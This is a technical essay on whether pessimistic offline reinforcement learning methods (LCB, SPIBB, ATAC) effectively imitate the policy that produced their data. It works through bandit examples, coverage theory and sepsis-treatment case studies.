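# Does pessimistic offline reinforcement learning defer to the policy that produced its data?

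## Learning from a fixed record of someone else's decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that turn a fixed record of past decisions into a rule for making new ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts what it does next. An offline learner must choose its rule before it acts, using a dataset that some other person or program produced. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to healthcare, education, robotics and driving as fields where this is attractive, since experimenting there is expensive or dangerous.

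Many offline methods are pessimistic. They judge each option by a low but plausible estimate of its value, so an option with few records looks worse than one with many, and the learner tends to stay close to what the people in the dataset did. This behavior resembles that of a new doctor who defers to the ward's habits until she has good reason not to. Whether the learner is actually deferring depends on how the methods work and on what one means by deference.

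### A hospital record as a decision problem

Septic shock is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure collapses. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and then must decide whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a reinforcement learning model for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals.

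The researchers divided each hospital stay into one-hour steps. The *state* describes the patient at that hour. It includes age, weight and other fixed facts, plus 14 measurements that change, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is whether to start vasopressin. The *reward* is a number that scores the step. It is someone's attempt to express what matters, and it can fail to do so. Here it combines survival with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use the study in *ABC'S of AI* to teach clinicians how to read such research. They report that a death scored −20 and a cut in the norepinephrine dose scored +1, and that the small rewards can add up hour by hour until they outweigh the penalty for dying.

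A *policy*, for which the usual symbol is π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its *value function* V^π(s) is the total reward one should expect from state s onward while following π, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s

Kalimouttou and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so an outcome 120 hours away keeps about 30 percent of its weight. Q^π(s, a) is the same total as V^π(s), except that the first action is a and later actions follow π. J(π) is the average of V^π over the states in which patients start. The *suboptimality* of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the best possible policy.

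The *behavior policy* is the rule that chose the actions in the dataset, and the *demonstrator* is whoever followed it. In a hospital, this rule is an unwritten mixture of many clinicians' habits. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) estimates it as the probability of each treatment given the patient's state.

Offline learning does not by itself tie the learned policy to the demonstrator. In hospitals outside the training data, clinicians had started vasopressin in 31 percent of patients, while the rule Kalimouttou and colleagues learned would have started it in 87 percent. Patients whose care happened to match the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81). Murray and colleagues are cautious about that figure because the model learned only from clinicians' past choices, with no record of what the other choice would have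 done for the same patient. The data also omitted factors that plausibly affected both treatment and survival, such as antibiotics and control of the infection's source.

### Copying the record or improving on it

*Behavior cloning* uses supervised learning to predict the action the clinician took in each state, then takes the predicted action. It does not use rewards. Matsson and colleagues fit a decision tree that sorts patients into groups with similar treatment patterns and, in the simplest version of their method, prescribe the most common treatment in each group. The resulting policy may not match any single doctor's, because it smooths out the differences among many doctors.

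Behavioral cloning copies good and bad decisions alike, but offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle distinguish between them. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning in some environments even when both are trained only on expert data. They find large advantages when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy.

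*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in trying to improve on current sepsis care. Imitation keeps recommendations near the evidence but reproduces current practice, while maximising estimated outcomes pulls a policy toward the treatments that cannot be verified from the records. One of Matsson and colleagues' variants falls between the two. It takes the k most common treatments for a group of patients and picks the one with the best average outcome. This is cloning when k = 1, but when k equals the number of treatments, the method simply picks the treatment with the best recorded average, and that comparison goes wrong.

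### Why the best recorded average fails

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the failure in real data. They applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose to choose from every four hours. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so aggressive treatment had a poor average outcome. Hardly any had gone without it, so there were almost no records that could lower the estimate for minimal treatment.

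*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and no later consequences, whose actions are called arms. One arm always pays 1/2. Another pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its true mean is 1/4. Suppose the demonstrator pulled the good arm 99 times and the bad arm once, and that single pull happened to pay 1. The recorded averages are then 1/2 for the good arm and 1 for the bad arm. A learner that chooses the arm with the highest recorded average picks the bad arm and earns, on average, 1/4 less per pull than it would with the good one.

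With one rare arm, this happens one time in four. With ten such arms, each with one pull on record, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Choosing the highest of many noisy averages favors arms that got lucky, and luck affects an average most when the sample is small. A larger dataset does not fix this by itself. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 up, there is a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the demonstrator chooses the best arm more than 90 percent of the time and the best-average rule still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation.

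Their remedy is to rank arms by a *lower confidence bound* (LCB), the recorded average minus a penalty that shrinks as observations accumulate:

score(a) = r̂(a) − L / √N(a)

Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward for arm a, N(a) is the number of times that arm was pulled, and L sets the strength of the pessimism. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average of N rewards between 0 and 1 differs from its true mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Allowing each of the |A| arms a failure probability of δ/|A| and solving for t gives L/√N, where L = √(log(2|A|/δ)/2). For two arms and δ = 0.1, L is about 1.36.

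| Arm | Pulls on record | Recorded average | Penalty | LCB score | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tried | 99 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Tried once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | −0.36 | 0.25 |

The good arm now has the highest score by a wide margin. (No arm can yield a reward of −0.36; scores below zero serve only to rank the arms.) *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why this works in general. If every score is below its arm's true mean, the chosen arm's true mean is at least its own score, which is at least the best arm's score. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best arm's true mean and its score, here 0.14. Uncertainty about the other arms does not affect this bound. The same argument holds with any other arm in place of the best one, so the learner does nearly as well as any arm with plenty of data.

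With different numbers from those in the example, the LCB rule can choose the arm the demonstrator pulled less often. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the worse arm 80 times, averaging 0.25, and the better arm 20 times, averaging 0.50. Cloning the most frequent action gives the worse arm. With L = 1.36, the LCB scores are about 0.10 for the worse arm and 0.20 for the better one, so the LCB rule picks the better arm.

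The rule's independence from the demonstrator depends on L. In the 80–20 case, the rule returns to the demonstrator's usual arm once L passes about 2.24, which corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.0002. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe the two limits: as L grows without bound, the penalties outweigh the averages and the rule always picks the most-pulled arm, while as L goes to zero, it picks the arm with the best recorded average. Cloning and naive maximisation are therefore two extremes of the same rule, at least in a bandit. For problems with many steps, they subtract a similar penalty while computing values backward from later states to earlier ones, so uncertainty about later states lowers the estimates for earlier ones.

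### Support and coverage

Counts describe only one dataset, so theorists use the underlying distribution to describe what can be learned from any dataset of a given kind. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record drawn from that distribution shows action a in state s. The *support* is the set of pairs for which μ(s, a) is above zero. It includes every pair the behavior policy could produce, even those missing from the dataset. The arm with a single pull is therefore in the support, although that pull gives almost no information about the arm's worth. In clinical terms, Matsson and colleagues describe a policy as staying within support if clinicians have some chance of giving each treatment it recommends to a patient in that state.

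The *coverage coefficient* C* compares the data with the best policy. Write d*(s, a) for the share of time, after discounting, that the best policy spends taking action a in state s. Then

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

In a bandit, C* is one over the probability that the demonstrator picks the best arm, so it is about 1.01 if the demonstrator picks that arm 99 percent of the time and 5 if the demonstrator picks it a fifth of the time. When the best policy needs an action the demonstrator never takes, the denominator is zero and C* is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, and that an offline learner cannot improve the coverage it gets from the behavior policy. Jiang and Xie point out that the learner may still compete with a weaker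 policy that the data do cover.

C* is at least 1 because both distributions sum to one. It equals 1 only when they are identical, which means the data come from the best policy. In *narrow expert data*, C* is at or just above 1, and the alternatives are rarely recorded or missing. In *broad data*, every action has a reasonable chance of appearing in every state that matters. If every state-action pair has probability at least μ_min > 0, the corresponding coefficient is at most 1/μ_min for every policy.

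A high C* therefore doesn't show how many treatments the data cover. In a one-step version of the sepsis problem, C* would be 25 for a demonstrator who chose among the 25 dose combinations at random, and also for one who gave the right dose 4 percent of the time and a single wrong dose otherwise. The random demonstrator's data would cover every combination, while the other's would cover only two. Jiang and Xie capture this difference by distinguishing all-policy coverage, which a learner needs if it relies on its raw estimates, from single-policy coverage, which is enough for a pessimistic learner to match one particular policy. C* also governs how fast the error shrinks as records accumulate.

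### What deference could mean

Few authors who work on offline methods speak of deference, and the word could cover at least three different things.

Deferring could mean copying the demonstrator's action when unsure. If the records don't show whether to start vasopressin at this hour, the learner does what clinicians usually do. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a pessimistic method for sepsis records and scores it partly by how often it picks the clinician's treatment and how much probability it gives that treatment. These scores measure how closely the policy resembles the clinicians, but they don't identify the cause. A policy may match the clinicians because the evidence was insufficient or because the evidence shows that they were right.

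Deferring could also mean never doing worse than the demonstrator. This *performance floor*, J(π̂) ≥ J(behavior policy), constrains how well the learner performs but not which actions it takes. In the 80–20 bandit, the demonstrator earns 0.30 per pull on average and the LCB learner earns 0.50, so the learner clears the floor by abandoning the demonstrator's usual choice. The guarantee is also only as good as the reward that defines J.

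Deferring could also mean handing the decision to a *mentor*, a demonstrator who can choose the action while the agent is running. An offline learner works from a dataset and has no one to ask, so it could do this only if its designers added a way to reach a person.

Whether pessimistic offline reinforcement learning defers to the policy that produced its data then depends on which of these follows from the penalty on poorly recorded options, and under what conditions. The answers may not hold in two situations. The reward may be wrong, so that a policy can score well on it without actually doing well. The demonstrator may also have made mistakes, some of them often enough to be well recorded.

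The argument that pessimism is deferential starts from narrow expert data, where penalizing everything unfamiliar leaves the learner little to do except imitate the expert. Some algorithms go further and explicitly fall back on the demonstrator's policy, which is the best support for the idea that the demonstrator's performance sets a floor for the learner's. A skeptic can answer that the penalty depends on how often something appears in the data, so the learner follows whatever the data cover well, no matter who acted or why. On another view, pessimism assumes that the data are good, and it looks like respect for the demonstrator only as long as that assumption holds. On the strictest view, a learner defers only if it has a mentor it can ask.

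## Why pessimism approaches imitation on narrow expert data

In narrow expert data, the action recorded most often in a state is usually the best one, and the LCB penalty tends to favor it. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved theorems about this tendency, and their results are the best statistical grounds for interpreting pessimism as deference. They also found a case in which the learner doesn't follow the expert closely enough.

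### How counts come to outweigh averages

Suppose the demonstrator pulled arm A more often than arm B, but B has the higher recorded average. The LCB rule picks A when the difference in penalties is larger than the difference in averages:

L × (1/√N(B) − 1/√N(A)) > r̂(B) − r̂(A)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side can't exceed 1, however high B's average is. The left-hand side grows in proportion to L, so past some value of L the pessimistic rule always chooses A. With many arms, the same comparison shows that it chooses the most-pulled arm once L is large enough. As L goes to zero, the left-hand side vanishes and the rule chooses the arm with the highest average.

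Let A have 90 pulls averaging 0.5 and B have 10 pulls averaging 0.8.

| L | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | B |
| 1.36 (90% confidence) | 0.357 | 0.370 | B |
| 1.48 (95% confidence) | 0.344 | 0.332 | A |
| 5 | −0.027 | −0.781 | A |

The choice changes at L = 0.3 / (1/√10 − 1/√90), or about 1.42. With the same hundred records, raising the confidence level from 90 to 95 percent therefore switches the choice from the rival arm to the demonstrator's favorite.

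With ten times the data in the same proportions, 900 pulls and 100, the choice flips only at L = 4.5, which corresponds to a δ of about 10⁻¹⁷. The threshold grows with the square root of the dataset's size, while L stays constant for a fixed confidence level. So for any fixed gap between the averages, the bias toward the most-played arm fades as data accumulate. There is also no such bias when the two arms have equal counts, because the penalties cancel and B is chosen at every L.

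The large-L limit holds only if every arm has been pulled at least once. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an unrecorded arm an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its score is −1 whatever L is. Under this definition, a very large L pushes the score of every recorded arm below −1, and the rule picks an unrecorded arm. An implementer who wants the imitation limit has to rank unrecorded arms last.

### With one state, plain imitation is better

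By Jiang and Xie's argument, the LCB learner's loss in a bandit is at most the best arm's true mean minus its score. That gap is at most twice the arm's penalty. If the demonstrator pulls the best arm with probability at least 1/C*, then N records very probably include at least N/(2C*) pulls of it. Putting that count into the penalty gives

loss ≤ 2 √( C* log(2|A|/δ) / N )

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is of order √(C*/N), and halving it takes four times as many records.

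When C* is 2 or more, no method can improve on that order in the worst case. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this by constructing two bandits that are hard to tell apart. One arm has a mean reward of 1/2 in both. The other appears in a fraction 1/C* of the records, and its mean is slightly above 1/2 in one bandit and slightly below in the other. The same demonstrator could have produced either dataset, so a learner can tell the bandits apart only by their rewards, which takes many records.

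Below 2 this construction breaks down. The demonstrator now pulls the best arm more than half the time, so the two bandits must have different favorites, and the counts alone show which is which. A learner that knows C* is below 2 can ignore the rewards and pick the most-pulled arm. It errs only if an arm with probability p = 1/C* happens to get no more than half the pulls, which has probability at most

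(2√(p(1 − p)))ᴺ

For C* = 1.25 and N = 100, this is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The LCB guarantee for the same data is of order √(1.25/100), or about 0.1.

That comparison somewhat overstates imitation's advantage, because 0.1 is the order of an upper bound on LCB's loss, and the actual loss can be much lower. In one example, the best arm always returns 0.5 and has 80 recorded pulls, another arm returns 1 with probability 0.45 and has 20, and δ = 0.01, so L is 1.73. LCB picks the worse arm if at least 14 of its 20 pulls returned 1. That happens about 2 percent of the time and loses 0.05, for an expected loss of about 0.001. This is a hundredth of the upper bound on LCB's loss, but still about a hundred million times the imitation bound for this problem.

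Raising L would make LCB behave more like imitation, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting works across the whole range. At C* = 1.5 they construct a bandit in which LCB loses at least an amount of order

min(L/N, 1/√N) × exp(−32L²)

L has to grow like √N for this to shrink exponentially in N, as imitation's error does. But the proof also uses a bandit with C* = 6 in which LCB loses at least a constant times L/√N, and that loss never shrinks if L grows like √N. (The theorem's statement and its proof define L differently. These formulas follow the proof, converted to a penalty of L/√N.) The result is about large datasets, since with δ = 1/N, its lower bound on LCB's loss at C* = 1.5 exceeds the upper bound on imitation's error only after a few thousand records.

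In a bandit with a mostly correct demonstrator, LCB defers too little, because a lucky run of rewards on a rarely chosen arm can still lead it to pick that arm over the demonstrator's usual choice. But imitation's advantage depends on knowing that C* is below 2. The records alone can't establish this, so someone has to vouch for the demonstrator. With an 80–20 split between two arms, C* is 1.25 if the popular arm is best and 5 if the other one is.

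### With several states, the advantage of imitation shrinks

A contextual bandit has several states but no later consequences. An example is a clinic that sees S types of patient and gives each patient one treatment. For two or more states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB learner's error is of order

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N

and that no method can do better in the worst case, at any C*. The learner does not need to know C*.

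The S/N term comes from states whose best action is missing from the dataset. If a state and its best action appear together about once in N records, the chance that the pair is missing from all N is about 37 percent. Because such a state is rare, a wrong choice there adds only about 1/N to the average loss. There can be up to S states like this, so the total is of order S/N. In a bandit, every record comes from the same state, so the chance of missing its best action falls exponentially with N (it is 0.2ᴺ when C* = 1.25). Adding a second state is enough to change the rate, because one of the two can be rare.

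The square-root term comes from states where the best action appears in the data but other actions compete with it. The learner must tell them apart by their rewards, with the usual 1/√N error. C* limits the total weight of such states. By definition, the best actions take up at least 1/C* of the data, which leaves at most 1 − 1/C* for all the others. Rashidinejad and colleagues count a state as contested if its best action has less than ten times the data of all its other actions together. A contested state's weight is therefore at most 10C* times the share of the data taken up by its other actions. Summing over states bounds the total weight of contested states by 10(C* − 1). The loss in each is its weight times the penalty on its best action, and adding these losses gives √(S(C* − 1)/N), up to constants and logarithms.

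In the remaining states, the best action appears far more often in the data than any other action. Every other action's penalty is then at least √10 (about 3.2) times as large as the best action's, and the proof sets L high enough for this difference to exceed the noise in the averages. The learner therefore picks the best action even if its true advantage is tiny and sampling noise hides it. This step of the proof comes closest to deference, because the demonstrator's action frequencies determine the choice when the rewards can't.

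At C* = 1, the data contain only the expert's action in each state. The square-root term is zero, leaving S/N, which is the rate of behavior cloning and which no method can beat on purely expert data. With 50 states and 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.005 at C* = 1, about 0.04 at C* = 1.25 and about 0.15 at C* = 5. Quadrupling the records divides the bound by four at C* = 1 but only roughly halves it at C* = 1.25.

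Choosing the most common action in each state worked very well in the bandit but can now fail. Suppose state X accounts for 80 percent of future patients and state Y for 20 percent. In the records, 64 percent of entries show the right treatment in X, 16 percent the right treatment in Y and 20 percent a wrong treatment in Y. C* is 1.25, since 0.80/0.64 and 0.20/0.16 are both 1.25. The most common treatment in Y is wrong, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every C* between 1 and 2 there is a problem in which this rule's error never drops below C* − 1. The LCB learner avoids the error here because the two treatments in Y have similar counts, so their penalties nearly cancel and its choice depends on the rewards.

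The example works because patients in state Y make up 36 percent of the records but only 20 percent of future patients. If the two proportions matched in every state, a C* below 2 would mean that the demonstrator was right more than half the time in every state. With enough records, the most common action in each state would then be the right one, and choosing it would give an error of order S/N for any fixed C* below 2, which is better than LCB's guarantee. Imitation therefore loses its advantage partly because the theory allows the records to contain a different mix of cases than the learner will face. Such a mismatch is realistic in problems with many steps, where a demonstrator's mistakes lead to states that a better policy would seldom reach.

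The size of the penalty in the proof also matters. The contextual-bandit theorem uses a penalty of √(2000 log(2S|A|/δ)/N(s, a)). With two states, two actions and δ = 0.01, L is about 116. If one state had arms A and B from the first example, in the same 90–10 proportions, the learner would stay with A until that state had about 660,000 records. The factor of 2000 is there to make the proof work, and nobody would choose it in practice. Still, the algorithm in the theorem is much closer to imitation than an LCB rule at 90 or 95 percent confidence is.

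### Many-step problems and an open conjecture

In a Markov decision process, each action also affects which state comes next. Here, Rashidinejad and colleagues use value iteration with LCB, the backward calculation with penalties described earlier. The table gives their rates for all three settings, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Range of C* | Guarantee for LCB | Lower bound for any method |
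|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | below 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Bandit | 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | all | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Markov decision process | within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
| Markov decision process | higher | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | as in the row above |

Powers of 1/(1 − γ) appear because errors build up over the effective length of the problem, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Apart from those powers, the guarantee and the lower bound match when C* is almost exactly 1 and when it is clearly above 1, say 1.1 or more. Between these values, where data from a good but imperfect expert would fall, they differ because the guarantee depends on C* and the lower bound on C* − 1. With 50 states, 100,000 records and C* = 1.05, the guarantee is about 0.023 and the lower bound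 about 0.0055, again ignoring those powers.

Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that LCB with value iteration is optimal for every C*, which would mean the gap comes from their analysis rather than the algorithm. Their contextual-bandit argument doesn't carry over to many steps. In a bandit, the learner is guaranteed to choose the best action if that action has a large enough lead in records. With many steps, an action's score also includes the estimated value of the states that follow, and an error in those estimates can outweigh the lead. The conjecture has some support from a small example with three steps, two states at each later step and two actions, where the best action has at least nine times the data of the other. They prove the C* − 1 dependence there for a variant of the algorithm, by treating differences in action value above and below about √((C* − 1)/N) separately.

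Later work settled how the number of records needed depends on the problem's length. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) reuse all the records in every round of value iteration, instead of splitting them into separate batches as Rashidinejad and colleagues did, and base the penalty on how much the value of the next state varies. The number of records needed for error ε falls to order SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²), which is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Li, Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound.

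This doesn't decide the conjecture, because their guarantee still depends on C* rather than C* − 1. Their lower bound uses a modified coefficient that caps d*(s, a) at 1/S before dividing by μ(s, a). With this cap, a coefficient of 1 no longer means that the data come from the best policy, so the hard cases in the proof need not involve near-expert data.

More recent summaries, including *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026), also state the rate in terms of C*. The latter adds that in bandits, with no restriction on coverage, even the best-average rule is worst-case optimal. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for data whose coefficient may lie anywhere between C* and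 2C*, a range too wide to distinguish a coefficient of 1.01 from one of 1.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues still presented the claim as a conjecture in their 2023 revision, and none of these later works proves or refutes it.

### The same error rate can come from different actions

Rashidinejad and colleagues write that LCB matches the performance of behavior cloning at C* = 1. They measure performance by expected reward lost, and the match holds up to constants and logarithms. Two learners can lose the same expected reward while treating patients differently. If two treatments are tied for best, a learner that always gives one and an expert who always gives the other both have zero suboptimality.

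The LCB rule and behavior cloning can disagree even on purely expert data. Suppose a state appears once in the dataset, the expert's action earned a reward of 0.2, and L is 1.36. That action scores 0.2 − 1.36 = −1.16, while any action with no records scores −1. The LCB rule as written therefore picks an untried action, while behavior cloning repeats the expert's. The rate still holds because a state with one record in N usually has little weight, so all such states together add an error of order S/N, up to logarithms. But since the rate doesn't depend on what the learner does in rare states, it isn't evidence that the learner defers there, where a cautious designer would most want it to.

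A fast rate also does not show that the learner is imitating the policy that produced its data. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) obtains an error of order 1/K from K recorded episodes when the best action beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Its matching lower bound covers data with coverage coefficients of 2 or more, which is far from the expert case. The error shrinks quickly in that setting because the rewards make the best action easy to identify.

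Whether a pessimistic algorithm falls back on the demonstrator can depend on details that the rates don't reflect. Rashidinejad and colleagues' value iteration starts with the most common recorded action in each state and an estimated value of zero. It changes the action only when a penalized estimate rises above the current value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no estimate can rise above zero until some state-action pair has hundreds of millions of records in a single batch. With any smaller dataset, the algorithm as written returns the demonstrator's most common action in every recorded state. Li and colleagues' algorithm, which has the better guarantee, has no starting policy and raises every negative estimate to zero. Where there are too few records to raise any action's estimate above zero, all the actions tie, and the algorithm may choose any of them without giving priority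 to the demonstrator's choice.

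## Algorithms that use the demonstrator's policy as their fallback

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that lower uncertain values from methods that restrict which policies the learner may choose. Lowering the values of actions that the data covers poorly doesn't by itself send the learner back to the demonstrator's policy, but a restriction lets the designer name that policy as the fallback. The learner then defers to the demonstrator in a much more literal sense.

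### Keeping the demonstrator's probabilities where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, assume that the designer knows the behavior policy π_b, for instance because it is the program already in use. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts the records of each state-action pair and compares the count with a threshold N∧. In each state:

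- an action with fewer than N∧ records keeps exactly the probability π_b gives it;
- all the probability π_b gives to the other actions goes to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.

The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats both rules until the policy stops changing.

Suppose doctors choose among treatments A, B and C for one type of patient, with no later consequences, and the threshold is 10.

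| Treatment | Records | Average reward | π_b | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

C failed all three times, but SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.1 because it has fewer than ten records. If C is worthless, the learned policy still gives it to one patient in ten, so SPIBB preserves the demonstrator's rare mistakes. The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an action with few records but can't raise it, and here it drops C. If C had succeeded all three times, both versions would still give it to one patient in ten, while an unrestricted learner would give it to everyone.

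Three records are too few to determine C's expected reward. The next table shows the expected reward per patient under two possibilities, assuming the averages for A and B are accurate.

| True mean of C | Demonstrator | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.458 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.520 |

SPIBB beats the demonstrator by 0.01 in both rows. The margin is the same because both policies give C to the same share of patients, so C's value cancels out. The relaxed variant does much better if C is worthless, but it does worse than the demonstrator if C is good and its three failures were bad luck, which would happen 2.7 percent of the time if C's true mean were 0.7.

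Laroche and colleagues extend this cancellation to problems with many steps. They treat a well-recorded action, plus any poorly recorded actions that π_b takes after it, as one long action. Every long action then begins with a pair that has at least N∧ records. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − (estimated gain over π_b)

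and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The relaxed variant has no such guarantee.

The bound is very loose. One of their test problems is a five-by-five grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records per state-action pair. Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantees of several such algorithms and also concluded that the guarantees need huge amounts of data to be useful. The theorem explains why the fallback works, but its bound is too loose to guarantee the performance of a policy learned from a realistic dataset.

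SPIBB does far better in experiments than one would expect from its bound. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1 percent of runs. Ordinary offline learning improved on the demonstrator on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. Relaxed SPIBB outperformed the demonstrator even in the worst runs, and strict SPIBB did slightly worse than the relaxed version. They also tested a method that maximizes worst-case return and has no fallback. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of moving it toward the goal, so pessimism alone did not lead this method back to the demonstrator's policy.

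The relaxed variant also relies on the demonstrator's judgment, though less obviously. A reasonable demonstrator tends to take better-than-average actions, so an action it seldom takes is probably poor, and dropping it usually helps. When a random policy collected the data, the strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one, which Laroche and colleagues attribute to the loss of this bias toward better actions.

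Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for departures from π_b in each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s, a) shrinks as 1/√N(s, a). If e = 1/√N in the example, moving a unit of probability from C to B uses about 2.5 times as much of the budget as moving it from A to B.

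Nadjahi and colleagues' main safety proof assumes that the average uncertainty about the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. If an action leads to two states equally often, each has about half the records and so about 1.41 times the uncertainty. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Scholl and colleagues' repaired version adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy must look at least as good as π_b when judged by π_b's estimated values. Nadjahi and colleagues had noted that their algorithms meet this condition if they stop after one round of improvement.

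A hospital has no written π_b. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate it from how often each action appears in each state. In the example, C would keep a probability of 3/93, or about 0.03. They prove that the floor still holds relative to the real demonstrator, with an extra loss that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories.

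### Pessimism about the gain over the demonstrator

SPIBB needs counts, which are of little use when almost every state is new. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a performance floor without them. Their method, ATAC, scores a policy by its advantage over the recorded actions, according to an estimated value function f called the critic:

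L(π, f) = E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

The average runs over the recorded states and actions, and f(s, π) is the mean of f over the actions π would take in s. A second quantity measures how badly f fits the rewards and transitions:

B(π, f) = E[ ( f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) )² ]

Here T^π f is the expected reward plus γ times the value f gives to the next state under π. For each candidate π, the critic f^π minimizes L(π, f) + βB(π, f). ATAC then selects the policy with the highest L(π, f^π). It therefore scores each candidate by a pessimistic comparison with the demonstrator, and β controls how closely the critic must fit the data. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism*. *Absolute pessimism* instead uses a low estimate of the policy's own return.

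The proof that the learned policy is no worse than π_b takes four steps:

1. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) = L(π, Q^π). The true value function Q^π would therefore measure the gain exactly.
2. Q^π fits the rewards and transitions perfectly, so B(π, Q^π) = 0 and adding βB to the right-hand side changes nothing.
3. The critic minimizes L + βB, so its total is no higher than that of Q^π. Since B is never negative, L(π, f^π) ≤ (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)). The score never overstates the gain.
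4. The score of π_b itself is zero for every critic, because f(s, π_b) is the average of f(s, a) over the demonstrator's own actions. The selected policy has the highest score, so its score is at least zero, and by step 3 so is its gain.

The argument assumes that the critic's function class contains Q^π for every candidate policy π, that the candidates include π_b, that data is unlimited, and that optimization is exact. With N records, Cheng and colleagues prove the same floor up to an optimization error and terms of order 1/√N and β/N.

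None of the four steps depends on the size of β. At β = 0 the critic need not fit the rewards, and it can penalize any difference between π and π_b that its function class can express. If π chooses an action more often than the demonstrator does, the critic assigns that action a low value. π can avoid a negative score only by matching the demonstrator's action frequencies, so the algorithm reduces to imitation.

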